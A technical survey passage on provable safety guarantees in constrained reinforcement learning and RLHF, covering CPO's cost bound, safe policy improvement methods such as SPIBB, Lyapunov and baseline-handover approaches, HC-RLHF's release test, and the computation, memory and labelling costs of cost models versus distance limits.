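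*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of the learned policy's costs with the baseline's. Its method, RAD, sorts both sets of costs from lowest to highest and measures the gap at each position. It then requires the total improvement to reach a chosen amount, which was 10 in the experiments.

As written, this requirement has a gap of its own, because it adds up the decreases in cost across positions and ignores the increases. Suppose every baseline reply costs 0. A policy whose replies cost −12 nine times out of ten and 50 otherwise has a total improvement of 10.8, so it passes. Its average cost is −5.8, so an ordinary average limit of −10 would reject it. Chittepu and colleagues say that their guarantee holds in full only if no position gets worse, and that training usually comes close to this.

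They also offer versions that give more weight to the highest costs. In the example, the policy would fail under a version based only on the worst tenth of replies. On Qwen2.5-3B, the version weighted towards the worst cases had lower costs in those cases than Safe RLHF, but a higher average cost. The cost model used in training classed 97% of this version's replies as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the baseline.

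The difference was smaller when an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. It rated this version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Another version, whose weights rise exponentially towards the highest costs, did better: it was rated less harmful in 28.0% and more harmful in 19.9%. The version that weighted all positions equally did no better than Safe RLHF.

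## What can be proved about safety

A proof can cover cases that no experiment has tested, as long as its assumptions hold. Safety theorems for learned policies differ in what they limit, when the limit applies and whose costs they include.

Most safety guarantees limit the expected cost, so individual runs can still go badly wrong. A limit on the average cost protects every run only if the limit is zero and costs can't be negative. If costs are never negative and average at most 1 per run, at most one run in ten can cost 10 or more. A designer who also knows the standard deviation can use Cantelli's inequality, by which at most 1/(1 + k²) of runs exceed the average by at least k standard deviations. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this inequality to limit tail risk.

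Theorems about Lagrange multipliers usually concern the final policy, so they don't rule out accidents during training. This matters most outside a simulator, where a robot can fall down the stairs while it is still learning. Theorems about cost also differ in whether they refer to the true cost or only to the cost a model predicts.

Many results also hold "with probability 95%". This usually refers to the data, meaning there is at most a 5% chance of getting a dataset that may lead to an unsafe policy. It doesn't mean that 5% of runs are unsafe.

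### How far one update can raise the cost

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) proves a bound on the cost of every policy produced during training. At each update, its algorithm, CPO, maximises reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit h_C and the average KL divergence from the previous policy within δ. The bound shows how wrong the predicted cost can be.

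Let π be the old policy, π′ the new one, and A_C(s, a) the cost advantage of action a in state s under π. Let ā(s) be the average of A_C(s, a) over actions drawn from π′ in state s.

1. On average, A_C(s_t, a_t) equals the cost of the step plus γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t). Multiply by γ^t and add these up along a path that the new policy takes. The values cancel in pairs, leaving the path's total cost minus the old policy's expected cost from the starting state. Therefore J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ā(s)]/(1 − γ), where the states come from the new policy's discounted visits.
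2. The designer has data only from the old policy, so CPO averages ā(s) over the old policy's states instead. If ε is the largest size of ā(s) in any state, the resulting error in the average is at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two state distributions.
3. That sum is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. A different action can send the agent to different states, and the effect can last for the rest of the run.
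4. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so its average is at most √(δ/2).

Putting these together gives

J_C(π′) ≤ h_C + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the bound permits an excess of about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing unless δ is below about 0.00005. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 requires a δ of about five billionths, the same constant as in the SPACE lemma of Yang and colleagues.

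The permitted excess can be large even when ε is well below 1, as it may usually be. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so ā(s) should be small if the new policy behaves similarly. If the KL were at most 0.01 in every state, not just on average, and no single action had an advantage larger than 1, then ε would be at most 0.14, but the permitted excess would still be about 200.

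CPO can underestimate how often a new policy will crash, which is the error the bound guards against. Suppose the old policy turns into a narrow alley on 1% of trips and nearly always drives slowly there. The new policy turns into the alley on 10% of trips and drives fast, which always ends in a crash. CPO evaluates the turn by what the old policy would do next, so the turn looks harmless. It weights the speeding by how often the old policy enters the alley, so it estimates about one crash per hundred trips, when the new policy will actually have ten.

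Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that subtracts a multiple of √KL from the reward and adds another multiple to the predicted cost. In theory, this update keeps every policy within the cost limit. But when γ is close to 1, the multiples are so large that the policy would hardly move, so CPO uses a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence instead. The cost can then exceed its limit, but the excess doesn't build up across updates, because each one starts from a new measurement of the current policy's cost. The theorem assumes that this measurement and the solution to each update are exact, and neither is exact for a neural network.

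The theorem covers every update, but with ordinary settings it permits almost any cost. This explains why papers appear to disagree about CPO. Achiam and colleagues say it nearly satisfies the constraint throughout training, whereas *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that are safe only at convergence.

Other papers have adapted the analysis to different limits. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) bounds the change in the largest cost during an episode, which better fits a constraint such as a robot arm's torque limit. *ACPO* (2023) bounds the long-run average cost per step. Converting CPO's bound to a cost per step leaves a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

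The inequality holds for any two policies, including a learner and a fixed baseline, so a distance limit caps the learner's cost. The cap is very loose when the distance compares action probabilities. Comparing occupancy measures, as in the *Correlated Proxies* bound, avoids the loss in step 3. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 per violation and a chi-squared limit of 0.5, the learner's total cost is at most about 8 if the baseline's is 1.

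### Doing no worse than the baseline

A hospital or online shop with a working policy may want only a guarantee that a replacement won't be worse. Safe policy improvement provides this guarantee from recorded data, without trying the new policy first. A policy π counts as safe if its true expected return is at least that of the baseline.

Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, assume that the designer has a simulator and knows how wrong it can be. For each state-action pair, e(s, a) bounds the total difference between the true and simulated probabilities of the next state. Their simplest method subtracts

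γ R_max e(s, a) / (1 − γ)

from the reward, where R_max is the largest possible reward. A policy's score in this penalised simulator is never higher than its true return. If the best score beats the baseline's known return, the designer adopts the new policy, and otherwise keeps the baseline.

This takes little computation but is extremely cautious. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 leads to a penalty of 9.9 times the largest possible reward. A second method looks for the policy with the best return in the worst environment consistent with the simulator. It takes more computation, but it finds an acceptable policy whenever the first method does, and sometimes when the first doesn't.

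The worst case can still be misleading if the old and new policies share the same uncertainty. Suppose a driver's old and new routes cross the same bridge, where the delay is somewhere between 10 and 30 minutes. The rest of the trip takes 20 minutes on the old route and 15 on the new one. The new route takes 45 minutes at worst and the old one 30 at best, so a cautious comparison rejects the new route. But the new route is five minutes faster whatever happens on the bridge. (By the same test, the old route isn't even as good as itself.)

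Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore compare both policies in the same environment. They look for the policy π that maximises

min over environments M of [ J_R(π, M) − J_R(π_B, M) ]

The baseline itself scores zero, so the best policy's guaranteed gain is never negative.

Sometimes only a policy that randomises can guarantee an improvement. In one example, there are two possible environments. One action gains 1 over the baseline in the first environment and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by tossing a fair coin gives an expected gain of one half in both environments.

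The problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst environment for a single given policy. In an ordinary worst-case problem, one can choose the worst outcome separately for each state and action. Here each choice can affect both policies, and the worst environment is the one where the new policy does worst relative to the baseline. If the designer knows exactly what happens under the baseline, its return is a constant and the problem becomes tractable. Petrik and colleagues base an approximate method on this case by assuming that the simulator makes no errors about the baseline's actions. If the baseline sometimes takes every action, this amounts to assuming that the simulator makes no errors at all.

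### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces a simpler way to avoid the problem. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If a pair appears fewer than N times, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N times.

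Suppose the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the data contain only four examples of the third. SPIBB keeps the third at 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.9 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. The third action's probability stays the same even if all four results were very good, which may have been luck, or very bad. A variant lets the new policy lower the probability of rarely seen actions but not raise it. The theorem doesn't apply to this variant, although it was even safer than the original in the experiments.

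The theorem builds on a count threshold from earlier work. If every pair appears at least

N = 8 V_max² · ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² )

times, then with probability 1 − δ the best policy in the estimated environment loses at most ζ relative to the best possible policy. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible size of the return. Real data almost never meet this condition, because some pairs don't appear at all. SPIBB applies the threshold only to pairs where the policy may change. With probability 1 − δ, its policy falls short of the baseline by at most

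ζ = ( 4 V_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( (2/N) ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − (predicted improvement)

For a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the original threshold is about 8 million examples of every state-action pair when ζ is a tenth of V_max. SPIBB's bound is less demanding because the designer can choose N. However, two returns can't differ by more than 2V_max, so unless the predicted improvement is large, the bound is informative only when N exceeds about 82,000. The factor 2^|S| also makes the required N grow in proportion to the number of states.

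The experiments therefore provide better evidence for SPIBB than the theorem does. Laroche and colleagues generated a random dataset, trained a policy with each method, measured its true return, and repeated this 100,000 times. They compared each method's average return over all runs and over its worst 1% of runs, which shows whether a method that usually does well occasionally does very badly. On randomly generated problems, SPIBB beat the existing methods on both measures. They also built a neural-network version that estimates the counts and tested it on a navigation task.

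The hard threshold treats an action with N − 1 examples completely differently from one with N. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget in each state:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a) − π_B(a)| ≤ ε

where the error bound e(s, a) shrinks with the square root of the count. This is a distance limit, in which total variation counts for more where the data are thin. Suppose two common actions have an error of 0.1, a rare one has an error of 1, and the budget is 0.1. The learner can move a probability of 0.5 from one common action to the other, but only 0.09 from a common action to the rare one. With 100 times as much data, it could move ten times as much, up to the whole amount.

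If the new policy's actions are, on average, at least as good as the baseline's in every state of the estimated environment, the loss is at most εV_max/(1 − γ). Without that condition, Nadjahi and colleagues must instead assume, roughly, that following the baseline doesn't quickly lead into states with much larger errors. Even then, the bound grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ).

According to a later paper by two of the same researchers, SPIBB and its soft version were the most reliable methods in their benchmark on random problems. The two tied with a variant of the penalised simulator for the best average return. On a task with continuous states, both clearly outperformed the other methods tested, and the soft version did particularly well.

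That later paper, by Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, deals with a baseline whose action probabilities nobody knows. They estimate them by counting, like the simplest clone described earlier. For n recorded runs, this adds

( 2 R_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( (3 |S| |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

to the possible loss and 2δ′ to the probability that the guarantee fails. In the 25-state grid with δ′ = 0.01, about 64,000 runs would keep the extra loss to a tenth of V_max. One step of the proof relies on an informal argument that the clone must be closer to its own training data than to fresh data. In the experiments, replacing the true baseline with the estimate cost little performance.

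### When "no worse" is not safe

All these theorems compare returns. If the baseline crashes once in a thousand trips, a policy that crashes just as often can meet their guarantees. So can a policy that crashes twice as often, if the reward penalizes crashes only slightly and faster trips offset the penalty. Calling such a policy a "safe improvement" fits the definition but could badly mislead someone outside the field.

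A designer can apply the same methods to cost by using −C as the reward, which guarantees that the new policy causes no more expected harm than the baseline. This is useful if the baseline's harm is acceptable, but the theorems don't establish that it is. The designer needs evidence about the baseline itself, such as years of accident records, because the data used for safe policy improvement may include very few accidents.

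### What a learned cost model adds to a proof

A theorem about expected cost remains true if the cost comes from a trained model, but it then limits the predicted cost. To get back to the true cost, the designer has to add the model's error along the learned policy's path:

true cost ≤ predicted cost + (average error per step) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.02 per step in the learned cost model adds 2 to the discounted total cost. The average is over the states and actions that the learned policy visits, for which the designer may have no labels.

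Limiting the learned policy's distance from the baseline can bound the cost model's error under the learned policy. Suppose the model's root-mean-square error is 0.01 on the baseline's behaviour, and the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures is at most 3. The average error under the learned policy is then at most 0.01 × √(1 + 3) = 0.02, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the previous section. A designer who wants a true cost below 5 should therefore limit the predicted cost to 3.

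The designer still has to measure the learned cost model's error against true costs. This is hardest for models trained on demonstrations, because several cost functions can explain the same behaviour.

### Testing the trained model on new prompts

For language models, a designer can train first and then test the result on fresh prompts. Chittepu and colleagues built such a test into HC-RLHF, their 2025 extension of Safe RLHF:

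1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model with a stricter cost limit than necessary, by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. This makes it more likely to pass the test.
3. Sample a reply to each test prompt and score it with the cost model.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost, which is the sample average plus t·σ/√m. Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of prompts, and t comes from Student's t-distribution.
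5. Release the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "no solution found", after which the designer may go back to the original model.

Suppose the average score is −0.5, the standard deviation is 5 and the limit is 0. With 4,000 prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound is −0.4 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is 0.14 and it fails. According to the theorem, the chance of releasing a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, however the training went. Unlike the CPO bound, this gives useful numbers, because it doesn't need to predict how training changes the policy. (As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with zero even when the chosen limit is lower. Anyone using a limit other than zero should correct this.)

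The theorem assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which fails when harm is rare and severe. Suppose one reply in a thousand has a cost of 20 and all the others have a cost of −0.01. The true average is just above zero, so the model should fail. But there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test prompts produce no bad reply, in which case the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues offer a version of the theorem based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the costs are bounded. Both versions assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, which is unlikely once people start looking for jailbreaks. The stated confidence also no longer holds if a designer keeps retraining and retesting on the same prompts until a model passes.

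The largest assumption is that the trained cost model measures harm correctly. The theorem defines harm as whatever that model scores highly, so any language model would pass if the cost model gave every reply a low score. Chittepu and colleagues also leave out Safe RLHF's label terms, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. The method ensures with high confidence that the average score is below zero, but it doesn't show that a score of zero is acceptable.

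In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a δ of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%, so the result fits the theorem. However, every candidate passed the test, so the experiment shows that the stricter training worked but reveals little about whether the test would reject an unsafe model. Another experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, used five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each setting was run only once.

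GPT-4, which was not used in training, also compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times. This is some evidence, independent of the theorem, of a real improvement.

### A cost allowance in every state

A different kind of proof is possible when the designer has a baseline policy that meets the cost limit and can predict its cost. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the baseline's predicted costs to define a set of policies that all meet the limit. The approach is named after Lyapunov functions, which in control theory are quantities that never increase as a stable system evolves.

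In the discounted setting with a constant allowance η per step, the function is

L(s) = V_C(s) + η/(1 − γ)

where V_C(s) is the baseline's expected cost from state s. The designer chooses η so that L equals the cost limit in the starting state. A policy belongs to the set if, in every state, its expected cost for the next step plus γ times the expected L of the next state is at most L(s). Applying this condition again at each later state shows that the policy's total expected cost can't exceed L in the starting state, which is the limit.

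After substituting the definition of L, the condition simplifies to requiring that the policy's average cost advantage over the baseline be at most η in every state. Suppose the baseline's expected cost is 2, the limit is 5 and γ is 0.99. Then η = (1 − 0.99)(5 − 2) = 0.03.

This condition avoids the weakness of the CPO bound. In step 1 of that derivation, the change in cost was the average of ā(s) over the states that the new policy visits, and the designer didn't know which states those were. If ā(s) is at most η everywhere, the average is at most η whichever states the policy visits, so the proof needs no KL term. In the alley example, driving fast has a high cost advantage in the alley, so the condition rules it out however rarely the baseline goes there.

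These allowances restrict the policy more than the overall limit does. Suppose the robot could reach its goal sooner by crossing a hazard once, at a cost of 0.5. This would stay within the overall limit, but an allowance of 0.03 lets the robot take the shortcut only 6% of the time. The allowance can vary between states, and the 2018 paper uses a linear program to construct the function. Even so, the policies that satisfy the allowances may not include the best safe policy, according to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019). A theorem guarantees that they do if, roughly, the baseline is already close enough to the best safe policy. The algorithm can also repeat the process, using each safe policy as the baseline for the next.

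With neural networks, the algorithm has to enforce the condition approximately. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes doing this either by adjusting the policy's parameters after each update or by correcting each action before the agent takes it. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) is a later method built on the same set of safe policies. For all of these methods, the proof requires correct cost predictions in every state, including states the baseline never visits. They also need a safe baseline to start from, whereas SPACE accepts an unsafe one.

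### Handing control back to the baseline

Another way to use a safe baseline is to keep it ready to take over. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) does this with an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the run to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following the baseline. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action, and otherwise the baseline chooses one.

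Suppose the limit is 5 and there is no discounting. The agent has used 2, and the prediction for its next action is 1.5 plus a margin of 1 for uncertainty. The total is 4.5, so the agent takes the action. A step later it has used 3, and the prediction for its next action is 1.4 plus a margin of 0.9. The total is 5.3, so the baseline takes over.

The rule works because, after any action that passes the check, the agent can immediately switch to the baseline and keep the expected total below the limit. At the next step, the agent either finds another action that passes or switches to the baseline. The learned policy can therefore behave quite differently from the baseline, as long as switching back would still keep the expected total below the limit.

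The pessimistic prediction comes from a model of the environment, learned from all the data so far. At each step, the algorithm adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty. The learner trains inside this model. A run ends as soon as the baseline would have taken over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can safely do better than the baseline, and a bonus for visiting uncertain states helps it find where this is possible.

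Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also prove that the total reward lost while learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proofs assume that:

- random disturbances follow a bell curve;
- the environment, the reward and the cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast;
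- the environment's complexity has a known bound, so that the model's stated uncertainty covers the truth;
- the baseline meets the cost limit in every environment that seems possible at the start.

The last assumption is hard to meet, but a designer can aim for it by training the baseline in a simulator with pessimistic settings. Like CPO's bound, the theoretical margin is very large. For a system with four state variables, γ = 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2 and costs of up to 1, the weight on uncertainty is about 5,900. An uncertainty of only 0.00001 at every step would then add about 6 to the predicted cost. If the cost limit were 5, the baseline would always stay in control.

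The practical version of SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and it also learns the cost function. The theorem applies to this version only if that disagreement is a reliable measure of uncertainty and the learned cost is accurate. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained baselines under altered dynamics, then continued learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all five tasks. It also improved on the baseline at least as much as any other method that stayed within the limit.

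SOOPER was then tested on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller chose actions 60 times a second, with delays in both steering and position measurements. The baseline came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five training runs, the final policy earned roughly twice the baseline's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although a model car hitting a tyre is a minor failure.

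### Checking a policy in many possible environments

SOOPER's uncertainty penalty stands in for the worst possible environment. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a finite set of environments from a Gaussian process and require the policy to meet a tightened cost limit in each. If they draw enough, at least one will probably be very close to the real environment, and the tightening accounts for the remaining difference. As data arrive, the algorithm adjusts every sampled environment to match the agent's observations. The policy passes this check before a run starts, so no baseline takes over during the run.

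Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every training episode has an expected cost within the limit. For episodes of 100 steps, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and costs of up to 1, limiting the tightening to 1 requires a sample that is within five millionths of the truth everywhere. They acknowledge that the proof can require many samples, and report that far fewer are enough in practice.

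The method also assumes that the designer can identify at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, in every environment that seems possible at the start. The paper argues that some such knowledge is unavoidable, because no first action can be certified as safe without it.

The starting policy also affects which policies the learner can end up with. The second theorem guarantees that, after a finite number of episodes, the learner finds a policy nearly as good as the best one it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, but would hit it under any policy in between. A learner that starts on the left may never discover that the right is faster.

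In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the limit in every episode. A version that checked only the average predicted environment exceeded the limit in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues then ran a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car, starting from recorded real drives and defining cost as the energy lost in collisions. Over three training runs, it improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit, whereas a version that averaged the networks' cost predictions had more costly collisions during training.

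## Counting the computation, data and labels

Yang and colleagues give computation as one reason to prefer a distance limit. They write that SPACE lets the baseline guide learning without "the computational burden of learning a cost function for the baseline policy". The one paper they cite for this claim doesn't support it.

### The cited paper and the missing comparison

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) study how a robot can predict what people do when they face risk. In one experiment, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. A robot that expected people to maximise their average score reached for the cups needed for the unstable tower, but people built the stable one in 75% of trials.

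Kwon and colleagues get better predictions from cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. This model adds five parameters to the standard one. The robot has to know the true rewards and probabilities in advance, so it doesn't learn any cost function. The paper describes its approach as "computationally efficient" but reports no computing times.

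The claim could still be true, but Yang and colleagues never timed SPACE against a method that learns a cost function. The five methods they did time it against all get the true cost from the simulator, as SPACE does. The table compares SPACE with PCPO, the one that ignores the baseline policy. The last column multiplies SPACE's time per update by the number of updates.

| Task | SPACE (seconds per update) | PCPO (seconds per update) | Updates | SPACE, whole run (hours) |
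|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point gather | 25.2 | 22.1 | 1,200 | 8.4 |
| Point circle | 51.2 | 35.1 | 1,000 | 14.2 |
| Ant gather | 110.5 | 386.9 | 1,500 | 46 |
| Ant circle | 94.0 | 148.9 | 2,500 | 65 |
| Traffic grid | 91.4 | 105.3 | 200 | 5.1 |
| Traffic bottleneck | 181.1 | 257.7 | 300 | 15.1 |
| Car racing | 971.6 | 993.5 | 600 | 162 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that SPACE takes the same time as the methods they compared it with. But PCPO was slower than SPACE in five of the seven tasks, and took 3.5 times as long in ant gather, even though it does strictly less work per update because it has no projection towards a baseline. Something else must explain the gap, perhaps other jobs on the same computer or policies that are slower to simulate. Its effect was large enough to hide the time that a distance limit adds.

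The experiments also ran on three different machines. Within each task, SPACE and PCPO used the same type of machine. In the two ant tasks, however, the fixed-penalty methods used a different type, so their times on those tasks aren't comparable with SPACE's.

SPACE also has to train an extra model, a critic for the divergence. In the gather, circle and racing tasks, this critic is a neural network with the same architecture as the policy.

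The timings also leave out the work of making the baseline. If the PCPO policy used as the bottleneck baseline was trained for the usual 300 updates, training took 21.5 hours, longer than SPACE's own run.

### What each method has to pay for

| Stage | Distance limit | Learned cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A baseline policy, or recordings and a clone | Demonstrations or labels, and fitting the model |
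| Every step | The baseline's action probabilities | A predicted cost |
| Every update | A critic for divergence, unless the penalty is part of the reward | A critic for cost, unless the penalty is part of the reward |
| When the constraint changes | Nothing | For constraint inference, more policy training |

A distance limit that compares occupancy measures also needs a discriminator, which brings it close to a learned cost model in computation.

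Yang and colleagues' claim is most plausible for the last row of the table. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning alternates between training a policy under the current cost model and correcting that model. If training a policy takes t hours and a correction takes t′, then n rounds take n(t + t′) hours. At point gather's 8.4 hours per policy, ten rounds would take 84 hours plus the time for corrections, compared with 8.4 hours for a single run with a distance limit.

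This assumes that every round starts from scratch. Continuing from the previous round's policy should take much less time. Anwar and colleagues call the repeated policy training "typically very time consuming" and also reuse old trajectories for several corrections.

### Measured times for constraint inference

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports running times for four methods, including VICRL and a version of Anwar and colleagues' algorithm. A single run took 2 to 4 hours on simulated robots and 10 to 12 hours on highway driving, using 16 CPUs and a machine with 12 GB of memory.

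*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports far longer times on two A100 graphics processors, averaging 80 hours for simulated robots and 95 hours for driving. These averages may cover several runs. Part of the difference comes from the algorithm, which repeatedly compares every learner trajectory with every demonstration during training, so the number of comparisons grows with the product of the two counts. In the benchmark's methods, the computation grows with their sum.

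Comparing these times with SPACE's would be misleading, because the simulator and the number of steps can easily affect running time more than the choice of restraint does. A SPACE run on ant circle took about 65 hours, at least 16 times as long as a benchmark run on simulated robots, although the benchmark runs also had to infer the constraint. But SPACE collected 100,000 steps for each of 2,500 updates, or 250 million steps in all. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) used only 3.5 million steps to train an imitation-based constraint method on a similar four-legged robot. For highway driving, it cut training from 2 million steps to 400,000 because the simulator was slow.

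Learning a constraint doesn't always require training policies repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues call the computation and sampling in online methods "unacceptable" where time is short or safety is critical. Their method fits a dynamics model and a cost model to the demonstrations without training any policies along the way. If the form of the constraint is known and it has few parameters, they can be found by solving a mixed-integer program, which standard software can often do exactly.

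The cost model can also need very little computation. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, CoLSafe, and uses it to tune a robot arm's controller without letting the arm hit an obstacle. CoLSafe predicts how safe a setting is from a weighted average of measurements at nearby settings. With ten times as much data, this takes at most ten times as much computation, whereas a Gaussian process in its simplest form takes a thousand times as much. But the designer must know how quickly safety can change between settings, and must start with at least one safe setting.

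Distance limits can be expensive too, as Rudner and colleagues found when their Gaussian-process baseline had to store many data points.

### An operation count for language models

A language model's computation can be estimated roughly from its number of parameters, N, without timing it. Processing or generating one token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A training update takes about 6N operations per token. The forward pass takes 2N of these, and the backward pass takes 4N because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the network's intermediate results.

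With PPO and a reward critic, each token of a reply then requires:

- 2N for the policy to write it
- 2N for the reward model to read it
- 2N for the critic to predict the remaining reward
- 6N to update the policy
- 6N to update the critic

The total is 18N. A reference model (the baseline) processes the reply once, which adds 2N, or 11%. A cost model and its critic add 10N, or 56%: 2N for the cost model to process the reply, 2N for the critic's predictions and 6N for the critic's updates.

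The count assumes that all the models are the same size, that training uses each reply for one update, and that the policy's own probabilities are saved during generation. It excludes the prompt and the extra computation for attention over long texts. With four updates per reply, the base rises to 54N, the reference model's share falls to 4%, and the cost model's share stays at about 52%.

Most of the gap between 2N and 10N comes from the critic, not from learning the cost. In ordinary PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so the reward critic covers it. If divergence had its own critic, as in SPACE, the distance limit would also add 10N. A designer could instead subtract λ times the predicted cost from the reward and use one critic for the result. The cost model would then add only 2N, but the critic would have to adjust whenever λ changed.

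Critic-free methods such as GRPO remove the difference. Adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights attached to a frozen model, lower the count for an update from 6N to about 4N because the backward pass no longer computes gradients for the frozen parameters.

| Training method | Base | Reference model adds | Cost model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics, all weights trained | 18N | 2N (11%) | 10N (56%) |
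| Critics, adapters | 14N | 2N (14%) | 8N (57%) |
| No critics, all weights trained | 10N | 2N (20%) | 2N (20%) |
| No critics, adapters | 8N | 2N (25%) | 2N (25%) |

These percentages measure operations rather than training time. A policy generates its reply one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently, whereas a reference or cost model can process the finished reply in a single pass. Either restraint will therefore probably lengthen training by less than the percentages suggest.

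The models also needn't be the same size. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to answer in Norwegian, with a KL penalty and no critic. Most of the computing resources went to another language model that judged the replies. The largest judge they tried had 123 billion parameters. By the rule above, a cost judge of that size would need about 22N per token just to process a reply, compared with 2N for the reference model. A cost model a tenth of the policy's size would need 0.2N.

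The reference model's 2N computation gives the probability of every possible next token in one pass. Samuel and colleagues therefore sum the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the token that the policy sampled. This makes the estimate less noisy and adds negligible computation.

### Memory

Memory can be the limiting factor before speed is, because the models have to be available at the same time. Samuel and colleagues kept four models loaded: the policy in training, a copy that generated the replies, the reference model and the judge.

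In commonly used number formats, a frozen model takes about 2 bytes per parameter. A model in training takes about 16, because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. For 7 billion parameters, that is 14 GB and 112 GB. PPO with a policy, a critic and a reward model of this size therefore needs 238 GB, not counting intermediate results or a separate copy of the policy for generating replies. A reference model adds 14 GB, and a cost model with its own critic adds 126 GB. In methods without critics, a reference model or a cost model adds 14 GB.

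If the designer trains the policy as an adapter and the baseline is the model before reinforcement learning, the reference model needs no second copy of the weights. The designer gets the baseline's probabilities by switching the adapter off and running a second pass, which still takes 2N operations. A cost model can share the same frozen weights if the designer trains it as another adapter on that model.

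### People's time

The operation count leaves out human labeling, which is often the largest expense. Samuel and colleagues had five native speakers compare 300 pairs of replies for fluency, and each speaker took roughly 15 to 20 hours, or 3 to 4 minutes per pair. Judging harm may take more or less time than judging fluency, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Suppose a designer wants 10,000 labelled pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter cost model, with one annotator per pair and 500 tokens per reply. At 3.5 minutes per pair, labelling takes about 580 hours. One training pass over the labelled pairs takes about 35 minutes on a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations a second. If the designer then trains a policy of the same size on a million replies, the cost model and its critic add about 49 processor-hours, while a reference model would add about 10. This difference in computation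 is small compared with the labelling time. Annotators also disagree about harm often enough that one label per pair may not be enough.

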